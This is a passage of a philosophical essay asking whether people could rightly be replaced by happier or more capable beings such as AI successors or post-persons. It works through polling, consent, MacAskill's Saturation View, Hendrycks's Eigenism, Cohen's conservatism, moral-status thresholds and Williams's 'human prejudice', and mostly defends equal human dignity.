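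Survey answers also depend on the options offered. In the Blue Rose survey, 58% said they would push a button to stop AI from advancing. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, reporting on a poll from September 2026, found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. These results are compatible, because someone who wants AI to slow down may still push the button if that is the only option.

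All these questions are about building AI or being governed by it, and someone could reject both without having considered replacement. The closest to a direct question is in the Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, where respondents rated possible reasons not to develop advanced AI. The institute lists "replacement" and "extinction" as the top reasons. These ratings show what worries people, but not how many would refuse a peaceful, voluntary replacement such as case B. A useful poll would describe the four cases separately, including what happens in each to people who refuse. It would also need respondents from outside the United States, which has only about 4% of the world's population.

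### Using a technology is not agreeing to its result

People who are impatient with polls sometimes treat behaviour as evidence of consent instead. They argue that because hundreds of millions of people use AI systems every week, those people have agreed to the future these systems are bringing about, whatever they tell pollsters.

John Locke argued similarly that a man who merely travels on a country's highways tacitly consents to its government's laws. David Hume replied in 1748 that one might as well say a man consents to the captain's authority by staying on a ship, even though he was carried aboard asleep and would drown if he left. The German judges who ruled on hijacked aircraft made much the same point when they refused to treat buying a plane ticket as accepting the risk of being shot down.

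Suppose a pharmacist starts using an AI system to check prescriptions because it catches dangerous mistakes. Ten years later, the chain she works for lets such systems decide what to stock and whom to employ, and the health ministry relies on them to write the rules. She agreed to the checking but could not have agreed to the rest, because nobody told her about it, and the chain would have replaced her if she had objected. Her use of the system would have counted as consent to the outcome only if she had known where it was likely to lead and could have refused without losing her livelihood.

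Her refusal would also have needed to make some difference. When one person among 8 billion stops using a technology, she loses its benefits without changing the future. So people can sensibly use something every day and still want the law to restrict it. Someone who drives to work may vote for a limit on traffic, because leaving her car at home would not make the road any emptier.

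## Whether people whose contribution is small or can be copied are worth less

One person among 8 billion makes very little difference to most things, whether she gives up a technology or keeps using it. It doesn't follow that she matters very little, or that nobody would lose much if something better replaced her.

Three separate claims can lie behind the conclusion that such people are worth less. For a woman who sorts parcels at a depot, they would be that a machine could do her job, that thousands of other people live much as she does, and that the universe is so large that nothing she does will ever be noticeable in it. All three may be true, but someone who wants to replace her still has to show that at least one of them weakens her claim not to be killed or pushed aside.

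### Work that a machine can do

Kant held that skill and diligence in work have a market price. A machine can sort parcels as a worker does, so a depot that buys one does not violate dignity as Kant understood it. The price of a worker's sorting skill may then fall to almost nothing, even though she sorts as quickly as ever, because that price depends on who or what else can do the job.

A worker's marginal contribution is what her employer would lose if she left and everything else stayed the same. This can be a misleading measure even of usefulness. Suppose a warehouse needs one guard awake at night and employs two, who both always stay awake. If either left, the warehouse would be just as safe, so each guard's marginal contribution is zero. But if the manager dismissed both for that reason, the warehouse would be unguarded.

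In the early 1950s the mathematician Lloyd Shapley found a way to divide credit without this problem. If a group's members arrive one at a time, a member's Shapley share is the average of what that member adds on arrival, taken over every possible order. Whichever guard arrives first makes the warehouse safe and the other adds nothing, so each has a share of one half. The shares always add up to what the group achieves together, whereas the guards' marginal contributions add up to zero.

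A Shapley share still depends on the other contributors. If the manager installs 998 cameras, each as good as a guard, the two guards' shares fall from a half to a thousandth each, even though both are as watchful as before. Dignity cannot depend on such a share, because then installing more cameras could reduce it.

People can lose their jobs to machines without anyone violating their dignity. A parcel sorter who is replaced may have a claim to notice or severance pay, depending on her contract and her country's laws. But her claim to her life and her vote never depended on sorting parcels, so she keeps both when she loses the job. Newborn babies and people with advanced dementia also have a claim to their lives, though they produce nothing for sale.

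Most adults pay for food and shelter by selling their work. If the price of all human work fell below the cost of living, a society that left everyone to the market would be treating people as if they had only a price. Kant's duty to further other people's ends is a reason to prevent this, though it does not determine how much each person should receive.

Hendrycks expects that once AI systems do most physical and mental work, people will compete for "standing" instead of wealth. Communities would have limited computing power for extending lives, and perhaps for restoring the dead from archives. They would give more of it to minds that seem likely to increase the community's wellbeing and that add something irreplaceable. People who lost standing through destructive behaviour could earn it back.

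In the early 1960s, Seattle had too few kidney machines for the patients who would die without one, and a committee of local citizens chose among them. Its members considered factors such as a patient's job, income, dependants and church work. Two critics later remarked that a nonconformist like Thoreau would have fared badly there if he had needed a machine. A lottery would also have turned patients away, but it would have given them no reason to think that anyone had judged their lives to be worth less than the winners'.

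### How a copied life can add less

A person can be hard to replace at work and still lead a life much like many others. Whether this similarity makes the life less valuable matters more if digital minds are possible, because engineers could then copy a life exactly. In April 2026, the philosopher William MacAskill presented a theory, developed with Christian Tarsney, on which similarity does matter. The theory appears in Forethought's draft *The Saturation View* and is a population axiology, which means it ranks outcomes containing different numbers or kinds of lives as better or worse.

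MacAskill compares two imaginary worlds. In Variety, a vast number of people lead excellent lives that are all different. In Homogeneity, the same number of people all live copies of the best life in Variety. He thinks Variety is better, but most theories imply the opposite.

A version of Variety with only three people, at wellbeing levels of 88, 89 and 90, shows why. Raising the first two to 90 would be an improvement under the Pareto principle, which says that a change is better if it helps someone and hurts nobody. The improved world has the same wellbeing levels as a world with three copies of the third person, and the anonymity principle says that two worlds with the same levels are equally good. The world with three copies is therefore better than the original three-person world.

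MacAskill rejects this result and compares lives to Michelangelo's *David*. Replicas of the statue have some value, but each new one has less the more of them there are. His theory applies this idea to wellbeing as follows:

1. Sort lives or experiences into types according to what they are like, leaving out how good they are. Arrange the types on a landscape so that similar ones are close together.
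2. Let each good life or experience add intensity at its own point and, usually more weakly, at points nearby. The better it is, the more it adds.
3. Convert the intensity at each point into brightness. The function that does this is concave, which means that each extra unit of intensity adds less than the one before. It is also bounded, so brightness can never exceed a fixed ceiling.
4. Add up the brightness across the landscape, do the same separately for bad experiences, and subtract the second total from the first.

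In symbols, the value of a world is

V = ∫ C(s) φ(I⁺(s)) dμ(s) − ∫ C(s) φ(I⁻(s)) dμ(s),

where I⁺(s) and I⁻(s) are the good and bad intensity at point s, φ is the concave function, C(s) is the most value that the point can hold, and μ measures the size of regions of the landscape.

MacAskill illustrates this with a simplified landscape, a three-by-three grid of cells. Barely good or barely bad experiences light up only the middle cell. Any stronger experience lights up its own cell and every cell that touches it. No cell can contribute more than 1. A world that endlessly repeats one experience can light up at most six cells, so its value stays below 6, while the value of a varied world can get as close to 9 as one likes.

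This blocks the argument for replacing people with a trillion barely happy minds, provided that barely good lives can cover only a small part of the landscape. MacAskill admits that he makes this assumption largely because it leads to the result he wants. He also accepts that some lives are barely worth living because their great joy only just outweighs their great misery, and that enough of these could still outweigh a smaller number of excellent lives.

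The value of extra copies depends on the curve. A simple one, chosen here for illustration and not taken from MacAskill, gives n identical lives a total value of 1 − exp(−n/1000). Each further life then adds the following:

| Life | Value it adds |
|---|---|
| 1st | 0.0010 |
| 100th | 0.0009 |
| 1,000th | 0.0004 |
| 5,000th | 0.000007 |

On this curve the first life adds about 150 times as much as the 5,000th, even though the two people are equally happy.

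MacAskill intends a far slower decline. In a follow-up post, also called *The Saturation View*, he explains that a second copy adds almost as much value as the original. The draft suggests that it might take trillions of trillions of trillions of copies to get halfway to the ceiling. With 10³⁶ in the formula instead of 1,000, the 8-billionth identical life would add less value than the first, but the difference would be under one part in 10²⁶. For any population that has ever lived on Earth, the theory would give practically the same answers as adding up wellbeing.

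He also says that the view is about the ethics of creating new lives, but the formula ranks whole worlds and doesn't distinguish people who exist from people who might. His statement therefore may not reassure the parcel sorter, who already exists. Forethought's draft acknowledges that if the theory counts whole lives, it can imply that we should help people with very unusual lives before people with common ones, even when the second group is worse off and would benefit more.

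MacAskill therefore prefers to count experiences, but the same difficulty then arises for common experiences. A reader of Forethought's newsletter pointed out that if enough people had already had a certain kind of perfect bliss, and nobody had ever eaten anything like an M&M, giving one person a single M&M could be better than giving that bliss to infinitely many more people.

A curve like this can be harsher than simple addition when we decide whom to remove. Suppose 10,000 people on an island lead almost identical lives, and a planner wants to kill half of them to make room for 1,000 minds of an entirely new kind, each as happy as an islander. If we add up wellbeing, the exchange is bad, because 5,000 happy lives contain more of it than 1,000. But if we apply the illustrative curve to each kind of life separately, the new minds add 0.63, while the killings subtract less than 0.007 because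 the surviving islanders live almost the same lives as those killed.

With MacAskill's much slower decline, this could happen only among astronomically many near-copies. His theory also only ranks outcomes, so it does not imply that anyone may kill to bring about a better one. People who believe in moral constraints will deny that a better outcome makes killing permissible.

In the version of the theory that treats good and bad alike, suffering can saturate too, so one more sufferer makes the world hardly any worse if enough people are already suffering in much the same way. MacAskill considers his view's treatment of very bad worlds the strongest argument against it. A prisoner in terrible pain has just as much reason to want help if a billion others are in the same pain.

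### Variety that benefits nobody

The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects that moving from Homogeneity to Variety makes some particular person's life worse without making anyone else's better. In the three-person example, one person drops from 90 to 88 and another from 90 to 89, and the greater variety in the universe does neither of them any good.

*The reified referent* illustrates the point with two people in sealed rooms who will never learn of each other's existence. In one world, both eat a wonderful meal. In the other, one of them has a foot massage instead and enjoys it exactly as much as the meal. Each person is equally well off in both worlds, but the Saturation View ranks the world with the massage higher.

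MacAskill replies that his claim is about the pattern of value in the world, not about whether variety benefits each person, and that anyone who thinks art or wild nature has value of its own must also give up strict Pareto. This is a fair defence of a ranking of worlds. Someone can think the world is poorer for losing a language, even if its last speakers were happy to switch to another.

MacAskill's second reply is harder for a believer in dignity to accept. Most of us would rather have many different joys than repeat our best moment forever, even if some moments would be less good as a result. MacAskill thinks the same may hold for the universe, because utilitarians do not treat the boundaries between persons as morally fundamental. He suggests, with some poetic licence, that we may all be living one life. But if we were, killing one person to benefit others would be like going to the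 dentist for our own later good, a comparison Nozick rejected.

Another reader of Forethought's newsletter, who has an identical twin with a very similar life, asked whether this gives him less moral worth than normal people. MacAskill can say that for practical purposes it doesn't, because one near-copy makes almost no difference to his worth. But if the reader's worth were the amount he adds to the world, it would be very slightly lower than if he had been an only child, and it would fall further with each additional brother like him. A commenter on *The Saturation View* wrote that if he had enjoyed an experience, nobody could persuade him that it didn't count because a clone had enjoyed the same one a week earlier.

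Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* argues, following Mill, that people find out which lives are worth living by trying different ones, so no theorist can map those lives in advance. This is a good reason to distrust anyone who claims to know that a certain kind of life is already well represented. But the argument protects people only as sources of discovery, so it may not protect the parcel sorter, who may be content to live exactly as her mother did.

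### What a person carries

Hendrycks's Eigenism, which weights each being's wellbeing by its connectedness to a community, protects existing people better. If u is the pattern that the community shares, the value of an outcome is

S_u = Σ c_u(i) · w(i).

Here w(i) is the wellbeing of being i, and c_u(i) is its connectedness to the pattern, a number between 0 and 1. Egoism and utilitarianism are special cases. An egoist gives herself a connectedness of 1 and everyone else 0, while a utilitarian gives everyone the same value.

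Hendrycks measures connectedness by a Shapley share. He treats the pattern as a mosaic of pieces of information and divides the credit for each piece equally among all who carry it. If the pieces are independent of one another, the formula is

c_u(i) = (1/H(u)) · Σ H(X)/n(X),

where H(u) is the size of the whole pattern, H(X) is the size of a piece that i carries, and n(X) is the number of carriers of that piece.

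Suppose a town's pattern contains 100 bits of information. One resident carries 10 of them, such as street names and football songs, and 1,000 people including her carry the same 10. Her connectedness is (10/1,000)/100 = 0.0001. Then an old neighbour teaches her a lullaby that nobody else remembers, and dies. She is now the only carrier of one more bit, which adds 1/100 and raises her connectedness to 0.0101, so her wellbeing counts 101 times as much as before.

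If she had died before she learned it, the town's total would not have fallen. The other 999 carriers would have divided her credit for the street names and football songs. The total would have stayed the same if everyone was equally happy, and risen if she was slightly less happy than the others. The same arithmetic applies to anyone who carries only what others carry. Hendrycks draws a similar conclusion about identical AI copies, comparing the deletion of spare ones to closing browser tabs.

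No real person is completely redundant, because everyone has private memories, many of which are also part of other people's lives. But if those memories are what protect a person from being replaced, someone with dementia loses that protection as she loses her memories.

The formula does well at rejecting mass replacement. Suppose 8 billion people with a wellbeing of 50 each together carry all 100 bits of humanity's pattern, which gives a total of 50. If a trillion artificial minds with a wellbeing of 1 each replace them and carry only 10 generic bits, the total falls to 0.1, and a quadrillion such minds would not raise it. Even if the trillion minds are added without displacing anyone, the total falls to about 45, because they take most of the credit for those 10 bits from happier people.

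The result is different for successors who know us well. Suppose they have a wellbeing of 90 and have learned 60 of the 100 bits from our books, films and conversations. With the people gone, the total is 0.6 × 90 = 54, which is more than 50. Hendrycks says he does not propose to replace embodied human life with simulations, and he regards a living being as the densest carrier of its own pattern. But under his sum, replacing people still raises the total if the successors are happy enough and carry enough of the same information.

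Hendrycks also estimates how connected others are to one typical person's pattern. The person herself scores 0.577, her spouse 0.093, a close AI companion 0.070 if it is sentient, and her best friend 0.020. A foreign stranger scores about 6 × 10⁻¹³. He calls these figures illustrative, and they put the AI companion's score at about fourteen times the combined score of all 7.8 billion foreign strangers.

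Hendrycks adds that we have much stronger reasons not to harm strangers than to help them. But he derives these reasons mainly from the benefits of living in a society where people restrain themselves, and from what persons do to maintain it. He does not treat a stranger's own claim not to be harmed as a separate reason.

### A right made from a logarithm

In an appendix, Hendrycks tries to build what he calls "the mathematical shadow of an absolute right" into the sum of wellbeing. He gives each being a number p for how irreplaceable it is, roughly the share of its connections with others that nobody could reconstruct in time. A being's wellbeing, w, counts as it stands when p is near 0, but is replaced by ln(w) when p is 1. If death means a wellbeing of zero, ln(w) falls towards minus infinity as someone approaches death, so no finite gain to others could make up for that death.

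The first formula doesn't work for lives that are worse than nothing, because negative numbers have no real logarithm. Hendrycks therefore gives a fuller version with a separate rule for negative wellbeing. For wellbeing of zero or more, it uses ln(w + 1) when p is 1. At zero this gives ln(1) = 0, which is finite, so the fuller version no longer provides absolute protection.

Suppose someone kills an irreplaceable woman with a wellbeing of 50. The new formula counts this as a loss of ln(51), or about 3.93. Raising an equally irreplaceable neighbour from 50 to 51 counts as a gain of about 0.0194. If they all have the same connectedness, 203 neighbours who each gain one unit outweigh her death, compared with 51 under plain addition. The formula requires about four times as many of these gains to outweigh her death, but it doesn't rule out killing her to produce them.

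Going back to ln(w) would create another problem, since one such death and a million would both come to minus infinity. The protection would also still depend on p. Hendrycks's examples of people who are hard to replace include the only doctor in a rural town and the last speaker of a language. If a second doctor moves to the town, the first becomes easier to replace and therefore easier to sacrifice. Hendrycks presents the device as optional and thinks the basic formula will usually protect irreplaceable people without it.

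### Keeping this one

In *Rescuing conservatism*, the political philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011) defended a way of valuing things that does not depend on what they add to a total or a pattern. He argued for a bias towards keeping what is valuable, even when we could replace it with something more valuable. We can value a thing as the particular valuable thing it is, or because of its special relation to us. He also considered, more briefly, the idea that we must accept some things as given.

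Suppose an animal shelter offers to swap a woman's old dog for a younger, healthier and friendlier one. She refuses, partly because he is her dog. But even a stranger with no attachment to him could think it wrong to put down a contented dog to make room for a better one. The farmer who replaces one happy pig with another overlooks this objection to killing a contented animal.

Cohen's idea applies to people whose lives resemble others', because something does not have to be rare to be the particular thing it is. If two people were exactly alike, killing one would still end that person's life, and the other's survival would not make up for what the victim lost.

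However, the bias is weaker than dignity. It applies to cathedrals and colleges as well as people, and a city may sometimes have good reason to pull down a cathedral. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of *Finding Oneself in the Other*, the collection that contains Cohen's essay, describes the bias as not absolute. In 2007, when the paper was circulating, Harry's *The Truth in Conservatism* quoted Cohen asking readers not to expect him to say how far practice should honour this conservative truth when it conflicts with other truths. Once successors existed, the bias would also favour keeping them.

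Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, points out that consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, can explain why there is reason to keep a thing in many of Cohen's cases by treating historical significance as a source of value. An old bridge, for example, has a history that its replacement lacks. This explanation works less well for people, because a newborn baby has almost no history and so would get almost no protection.

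Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, prefers what he calls object-affecting conservatism. On this view, the reason to preserve a valuable object is what would happen to the object, not merely that it already exists or that someone has a certain attitude to it. This fits persons better. If someone kills the parcel sorter to make room for a happier woman, the act is wrong mainly because of what it does to the parcel sorter.

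### The size of the universe

The parcel sorter may also feel unimportant when she looks at the night sky. There are hundreds of billions of galaxies, and none of them would be any different if she had never lived. Danaher (2013), in *Are we cosmically insignificant?*, replies that something with intrinsic value does not lose that value by being in a large universe.

Guy Kahane takes seriously the worry about cosmic insignificance, which many philosophers dismiss as a confusion. In a paper whose abstract appears in the blog post *Kahane on Cosmic Insignificance*, he argues that it makes sense to call something significant or insignificant from the point of view of the whole universe. Its significance depends on how its value compares with the value of everything else there is. Empty space and burning gas have no value of their own, so they do not make us less significant. If there is no other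 life in the universe, humanity may be enormously significant.

This kind of significance can change without anything happening to the people who have it. Suppose the 8 billion people on Earth are the only valuable beings in the universe, and a trillion artificial minds then appear in a distant galaxy. Each person goes from being one of 8 billion valuable beings to being one of about a trillion. The people on Earth don't notice the change, and it gives no one the right to treat them in ways that were forbidden before.

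A related difficulty is that, if an added life is worth less when similar lives exist, which of two people it would be better to create can depend on how people lived in ancient Egypt. *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies*, a 2023 paper Tarsney himself co-wrote, objects to a rival theory partly on these grounds. MacAskill answers that on his view each life lights up only a tiny part of the landscape, so the Egyptians matter only if their lives were very like the new one.

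This answer may not be enough if the universe is infinite. If it is also sufficiently varied, lives of every kind may already exist in infinite numbers, and every part of the landscape would already be as bright as it can be. On the simplest version of the theory, one life more or less would then make no difference. Forethought's draft concedes that we may live in such a universe and offers a version on which each life still adds an infinitely small amount. One reader objected that, on the simplest version, people could commit murder without making the world any worse. On the revised version, each murder would make the world worse, but only by an infinitely small amount, which still doesn't adequately account for what the murderer did.

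### From adding little to having a weak claim

A person can add little value and still have a strong claim. A bus driver has £300 in a bank that holds £500 billion, and ten million other customers have the same balance. If her money disappeared, it would make no visible difference to the bank's accounts, but the bank would still owe her the full £300. A manager who took her money could not defend himself by saying that the sum was negligible and that millions of identical ones remained. If that defence worked, he could use it again for each of the other ten million customers and take more than £3 billion in total.

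People's contributions do affect some of their claims. A violinist who can no longer play in tune has a weaker claim to her seat in the orchestra, because the seat exists for the music. During the COVID-19 pandemic, many countries vaccinated nurses early because patients depended on them. Countries could do this without believing that a nurse's life was worth more than a cleaner's.

We can test whether a claim depends on contribution by asking whether a person would have it before contributing anything. Nobody is entitled to a month's wages before doing or agreeing to do any work. But an hour after birth, a baby already has a claim not to be killed, even though she has done nothing useful, is hard to tell apart from the baby in the next cot, and is unknown to almost everyone.

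## Whether more capable or happier beings would have a higher claim

A newborn baby's claim not to be killed doesn't depend on what she contributes, but someone else's claim might still be stronger. Many people who welcome replacement expect the successors to be better than us, and Faggella builds that expectation into the phrase "worthy successor". Anyone who argues this way has to say how the successors would be better, because intelligence, good conduct and a capacity for happiness entitle their holders to different things.

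### Cleverer, kinder or happier

Thomas Jefferson wrote in 1809 that Newton's superior understanding had not made him "lord of the person or property of others". Newton's ability gave him a good claim to a chair of mathematics, but not to his neighbour's home. Jefferson made the remark while discussing the abilities of black people, and he did not live by it, since he enslaved hundreds of them during his life.

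Intelligence is also only part of what people are. Vallor (2024), in *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, recalls asking Yoshua Bengio how a machine without empathy or conscious self-reflection could become superhuman "merely by being a faster problem-solver". Her objection holds for a machine that is only faster, though it might not hold for one with an inner life of its own.

Being morally better than other people would not give someone a right to what they own, though better conduct seems a more respectable ground for a claim than greater capability or happiness. *Moral Enhancement* (Douglas, 2008) considers biomedical technology that would give people morally better motives. Suppose such a treatment made a man much kinder and fairer than his neighbours. They might trust him with their keys or elect him as a judge, but he would not acquire a right to their houses. Taking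 the houses because he was kinder would be unkind and unfair, so his neighbours would doubt that the treatment had worked. A utilitarian might say that a truly good man would take the houses if he could do more good with them, but that argument rests on the total good produced, not on his goodness.

Nozick invented the best-known example of superior happiness. His "utility monster" gains so much more from everything it consumes than other people lose that utilitarians would have to let it consume them all. It is natural to reply that even a monster eventually gets full. Suppose, then, that a share of size x gives an ordinary person √x units of wellbeing, so that each extra spoonful adds less than the one before, and gives the monster k√x. With one monster and N people, the total is

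k√m + N√p,

where m is the monster's share and p is each person's. This total is greatest when one more spoonful would do the same good wherever it went, which happens when m = k²p. With 10,000 people and k = 100, the monster gets as much as all of them together. With k = 1,000 it gets 99% of everything, and each person is left with about a hundredth of an equal share.

Derek Parfit objected that we cannot even dimly imagine the life of Robert Nozick's "utility monster", a creature that would get far more wellbeing than people do from the same resources. But Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom argued in "Sharing the World with Digital Minds" (2021) that engineers might one day build such minds.

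A greater capacity for wellbeing matters when someone is distributing goods that nobody yet has a claim to. A nurse with one dose of morphine gives it to the patient in more pain. She counts both patients' interests equally, but one has more at stake. A utility monster could have more at stake in almost everything, so it might deserve a great deal without ranking above anyone. It would still not be entitled to a person's life or body, because those are not unclaimed goods.

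### Status that rises and status that levels off

Some people think that superior beings would also have a higher moral status, so that their interests would count for more even when they had no more at stake. Whether this is possible depends on how a capacity such as reason gives a being its status. On a scalar account, status rises with the capacity. On a threshold account, everyone who has enough of the capacity has the same status. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls compared this to the points inside a circle, which are all equally inside it even though some are nearer the centre.

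People differ in how well they reason, so anyone who bases equal dignity on reason has to say that everyone above some threshold has the same dignity, and explain why differences above it don't matter. The political philosopher Ian Carter suggested in 2011 that respecting people as agents partly means declining to grade them. Similarly, a polling clerk checks that a voter is on the register but does not test her knowledge of economics.

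Agar (2012), in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*, borrows the philosopher Thomas Douglas's distinction between strong and weak thresholds. Above a strong threshold, no improvement in the capacity changes a being's moral status. Above a weak threshold, moderate improvements do not change it, but very large ones could. A language school uses weak thresholds when it puts students with quite different levels of Spanish in the same intermediate class but sends the best to the advanced one.

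Suppose we could score reasoning on one scale, with a dog at 10, people between 60 and 140, and a successor at 10,000. The accounts would rank them like this:

| | Dog (10) | Slow reasoner (60) | Quick reasoner (140) | Successor (10,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar | 10 | 60 | 140 | 10,000 |
| Strong threshold at 50 | Below a person | Person | Person | Person |
| Weak thresholds at 50 and 5,000 | Below a person | Person | Person | Above a person |

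Both threshold accounts treat all people as equals. We therefore can't tell from human equality whether there is a second, higher threshold, because nobody alive would be close to it.

### Whether there could be post-persons

Allen Buchanan defended a single threshold for the moral status of persons in *Moral Status and Human Enhancement* (2009). He starts from what he calls the moral equality assumption, that everybody with the characteristics needed to be a person has the same moral status. Being a person requires the capacity to reason about what to do, or to give other people reasons and respond to theirs. Because status depends on having this capacity, drugs or implants that sharpened it would produce "an enhanced person" and not a being of higher rank, which philosophers call a post-person. Buchanan grants that post-persons could be possible even if we can't imagine them, but he finds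 the idea unconvincing until somebody describes what the higher threshold would be like.

A more capable being plausibly would not have a higher claim than a person. If a person can understand a reason, others should argue with her instead of coercing her. A being that grasped reasons a thousand times faster would deserve the same treatment, and it is hard to say what more it would be owed for its speed. The National Humanities Center's *Enhancing Moral Status?* (2011) describes genetically modified mice that have better memories and live up to 65% longer than other mice. Few people would think a laboratory owes these mice a new kind of respect.

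Agar replies that we should expect to have trouble describing post-persons, because anyone who really understood the reasoning that sets them apart could reason that way, at least haltingly, and so would be one of them. Our failure to describe them therefore doesn't show that they are impossible. He then argues that they probably are possible. Rocks have no moral status, sheep have some and persons have more. Reasoning can improve without limit, so after three levels of moral status in the small range we know, it would be surprising if there were no fourth in the vast range above.

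Three levels of moral status are weak evidence for a fourth, as Agar more or less admits, and the lowest is that of a rock. Each step up from there lets others relate to a being in a new way. They can wrong it once it can feel, and justify themselves to it once it can reason. Doing the same reasoning better does not obviously add another relation of this kind.

Agar thinks we should defer on moral status to sincere beings who reason about it better than we do, just as he accepts that 0.999… equals 1 because better mathematicians say so. But post-persons would gain a great deal by concluding that they outrank us, while mathematicians gain nothing from the value of 0.999…. The post-persons' sincerity would be little reassurance, since many slaveholders were sincere too.

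Some critics think that Buchanan's own premises commit him to accepting that post-persons, beings with a higher moral status than persons, are possible. *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Respect Post-Persons* argues that anyone who reserves a special respect for persons, above other sentient beings, should give radically enhanced persons a higher status still. This argument is more convincing if dogs and people differ only in degree. David DeGrazia, who believes that post-persons are conceivable, concedes in *Genetic Enhancement, Post-persons, and Moral Status* (2012) that Buchanan makes "a decent case" that dogs are not accountable for reasons. If dogs are not accountable at all, people differ from dogs in a way that post-persons would not differ from people.

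### What post-persons could do to us

McMahan argues that inviolability comes in degrees, so a being could have a higher status than persons even if persons are already inviolable. He thinks it would be permissible to sacrifice a few workers at a nuclear power plant to stop the reactor from destroying a town, so sacrificing a person is very hard to justify, but not impossible. Sacrificing a post-person could be even harder to justify. Suppose that one may kill a person only to save a million others, and that each post-person counts as ten persons. Killing one post-person would then be justified only if it saved ten million people, while killing one of us would be justified if it saved just 100,000 post-persons.

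Such emergencies are rare. Agar is more worried about what he calls supreme opportunities, in which someone could secure a great benefit by sacrificing others. We let doctors experiment on monkeys, but we do not let them run lethal experiments on people, even when the knowledge would be very valuable. Post-persons might study their diseases in us for the same reason that we study ours in monkeys. Agar assumes that they would treat us exactly as we deserved, so we could complain only about whoever had created beings entitled to perform the experiments. He also mentions the futurist Ray Kurzweil's prediction that enhanced minds will turn all matter into material for thought, which could include our brains. On Agar's view, then, case A might be permissible if post-persons carried it out.

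Whether more capable or happier beings would have a higher claim depends on why people may not be sacrificed for others' benefit now. One possible reason is that people can reason, which would still be true after the arrival of post-persons, beings with a higher moral status than ours. Another is that nobody has a higher status than people, which would then stop being true. Agar prefers the second explanation because we already use beings of lower status to benefit those of higher status, as when we feed carrots to rabbits or use monkeys to help people.

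His examples fit the first explanation equally well, because carrots and monkeys lack the capacity it relies on. The second explanation also has a strange consequence. If people are protected because they have the highest status around, a monkey on an island without people should have the protection that people have now, and should lose it when a fishing boat lands, even though the monkey hasn't changed. A woman wouldn't change either if the first post-person woke up in a laboratory across town, and someone who believes that she has no equivalent will say that she keeps her protection.

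Douglas (2012), in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, agrees with Agar that post-persons are possible but denies that it would be wrong to create them. Douglas accepts that monkeys are probably worse off because people exist, but people often mistreat monkeys, whereas Agar's post-persons never mistreat anyone. The relevant comparison for us is therefore how monkeys would fare among people who treated them only as morality allows.

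Douglas also imagines a world with every animal except people, and an observer who can add people to it. Adding them would make life worse for the other animals, but it isn't clear that the observer should refrain, since many of the people would have rich lives. Persson (2013), in *Is Agar biased against 'post-persons'?*, similarly objects that Agar assumes whatever is bad for mere persons must be bad overall. Catholic Exchange's *Dangerous* quotes Persson's suggestion that morally wiser post-persons might help us avoid catastrophe.

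These replies show that creating post-persons could be good on balance, but not that post-persons, once created, may use us. Douglas (2013), in *Human enhancement and supra-personal moral status*, adds that even if ordinary people became less immune to permissible harm, the overall distribution of immunity might be no worse. But a believer in dignity does not think that one person's gain in immunity makes up for another's loss.

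In *We must not create beings with moral standing superior to our own* (2013), Agar again defended banning enhancement that goes far beyond human capacities. In *The perils of post-persons* (2013), Robert Sparrow argued that post-persons are easier to conceive of, and more dangerous, than Agar thinks. Someone who holds Buchanan's view also has reason to worry, because beings who wrongly believed they outranked us could do as much damage as beings who did.

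### Williams and the benevolent aliens

The British philosopher Bernard Williams defended putting people first without claiming that they have any special rank in the universe. In "The Human Prejudice", a lecture published after his death, he argued that there is no cosmic point of view from which anything could be important or unimportant. When we rescue a man from a fire before we rescue a dog, we need only believe that human beings matter more to us. According to *The Human Prejudice*, the University of Oregon's announcement of the lecture, Williams thought that philosophers who call this a prejudice are trying "to project human attitudes onto the universe".

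Williams imagined benevolent aliens, wiser and better than we are, who come to know us well. They conclude that the world would be better without our prejudices and some of our cultural peculiarities, which they offer to remove painlessly, or perhaps that it would be better without us. *A Sensible Speciesism?* (Grau, 2016) quotes Williams's doubt that "personists" could refuse. Personists are philosophers who base a being's claims on properties such as rationality instead of its being human. If the aliens have more of those properties, personists cannot be sure that their wish to resist isn't "just another self-serving prejudice". Williams thought that the resisters could appeal to loyalty to their species, and that the remaining question would be which side one is on.

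People's loyalty to one another gives them a reason to resist Williams's aliens, but it does not give the aliens a reason to stop, since they can be loyal to their own kind too. Suppose the inhabitants of a third planet have the only fuel that the aliens' ships can use. Human dignity would give those inhabitants a reason not to sell fuel for removing people, but people's loyalty to one another would not.

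So Williams does not defend equal dignity, and Grau says that giving moral weight to being human is compatible with some nonhumans having an equal or even higher status. However, a believer in dignity can still object that the aliens propose to destroy people, or rebuild their minds, without their agreement. The objection would be just as good if we planned to do the same to the aliens.

Williams might say that a worth above all price is the same cosmic importance he rejected. This is a fair challenge to anyone who thinks of dignity as a value that makes the universe better by existing in it. It is less troubling on Bader's reading, where dignity is a status that limits how agents may treat one another. Such limits can bind agents without having cosmic importance, just as a promise binds the person who made it.

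### The charge of speciesism

Critics call a preference for human beings as such "speciesism", by analogy with racism and sexism. The bioethicist Julian Savulescu made this charge against Williams. He says that being human is only a matter of having a certain chromosomal structure or being able to interbreed, and that this has no more moral importance than skin colour. He asks what we would do if we discovered that half the people we know are made of silicon instead of carbon. We would probably carry on as before, which suggests that we never valued them for their biology.

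Grau replies that "human being" is an everyday concept, much older than genetics. We would count our silicon neighbours as human in that sense. But this reply creates a problem for anyone who wants to exclude artificial minds from humanity, since a machine that lived among us for long enough might also come to count as human.

Savulescu also argues that because we withdraw feeding tubes from some patients with severe brain damage, we don't really value human life without the capacities of a person. Grau answers with Cora Diamond's observation that we don't eat our dead, which is hard to explain if we value people only for their ability to reason or feel. Diamond (2018), in *Bernard Williams on the Human Prejudice*, reads Williams as criticising the comparison with racism and sexism, and thinks his essay has been misunderstood. Patrone (2013), in *In Defense of the ‘Human Prejudice’*, defends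 Williams against Savulescu in particular.

A set of critical teaching notes, *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)*, argues that anyone who appeals to loyalty has to explain which loyalties are acceptable, since people are loyal to their race as well as to their friends. Williams knew that lies and violence often go with such feelings, but he did not offer a test for acceptable loyalties.

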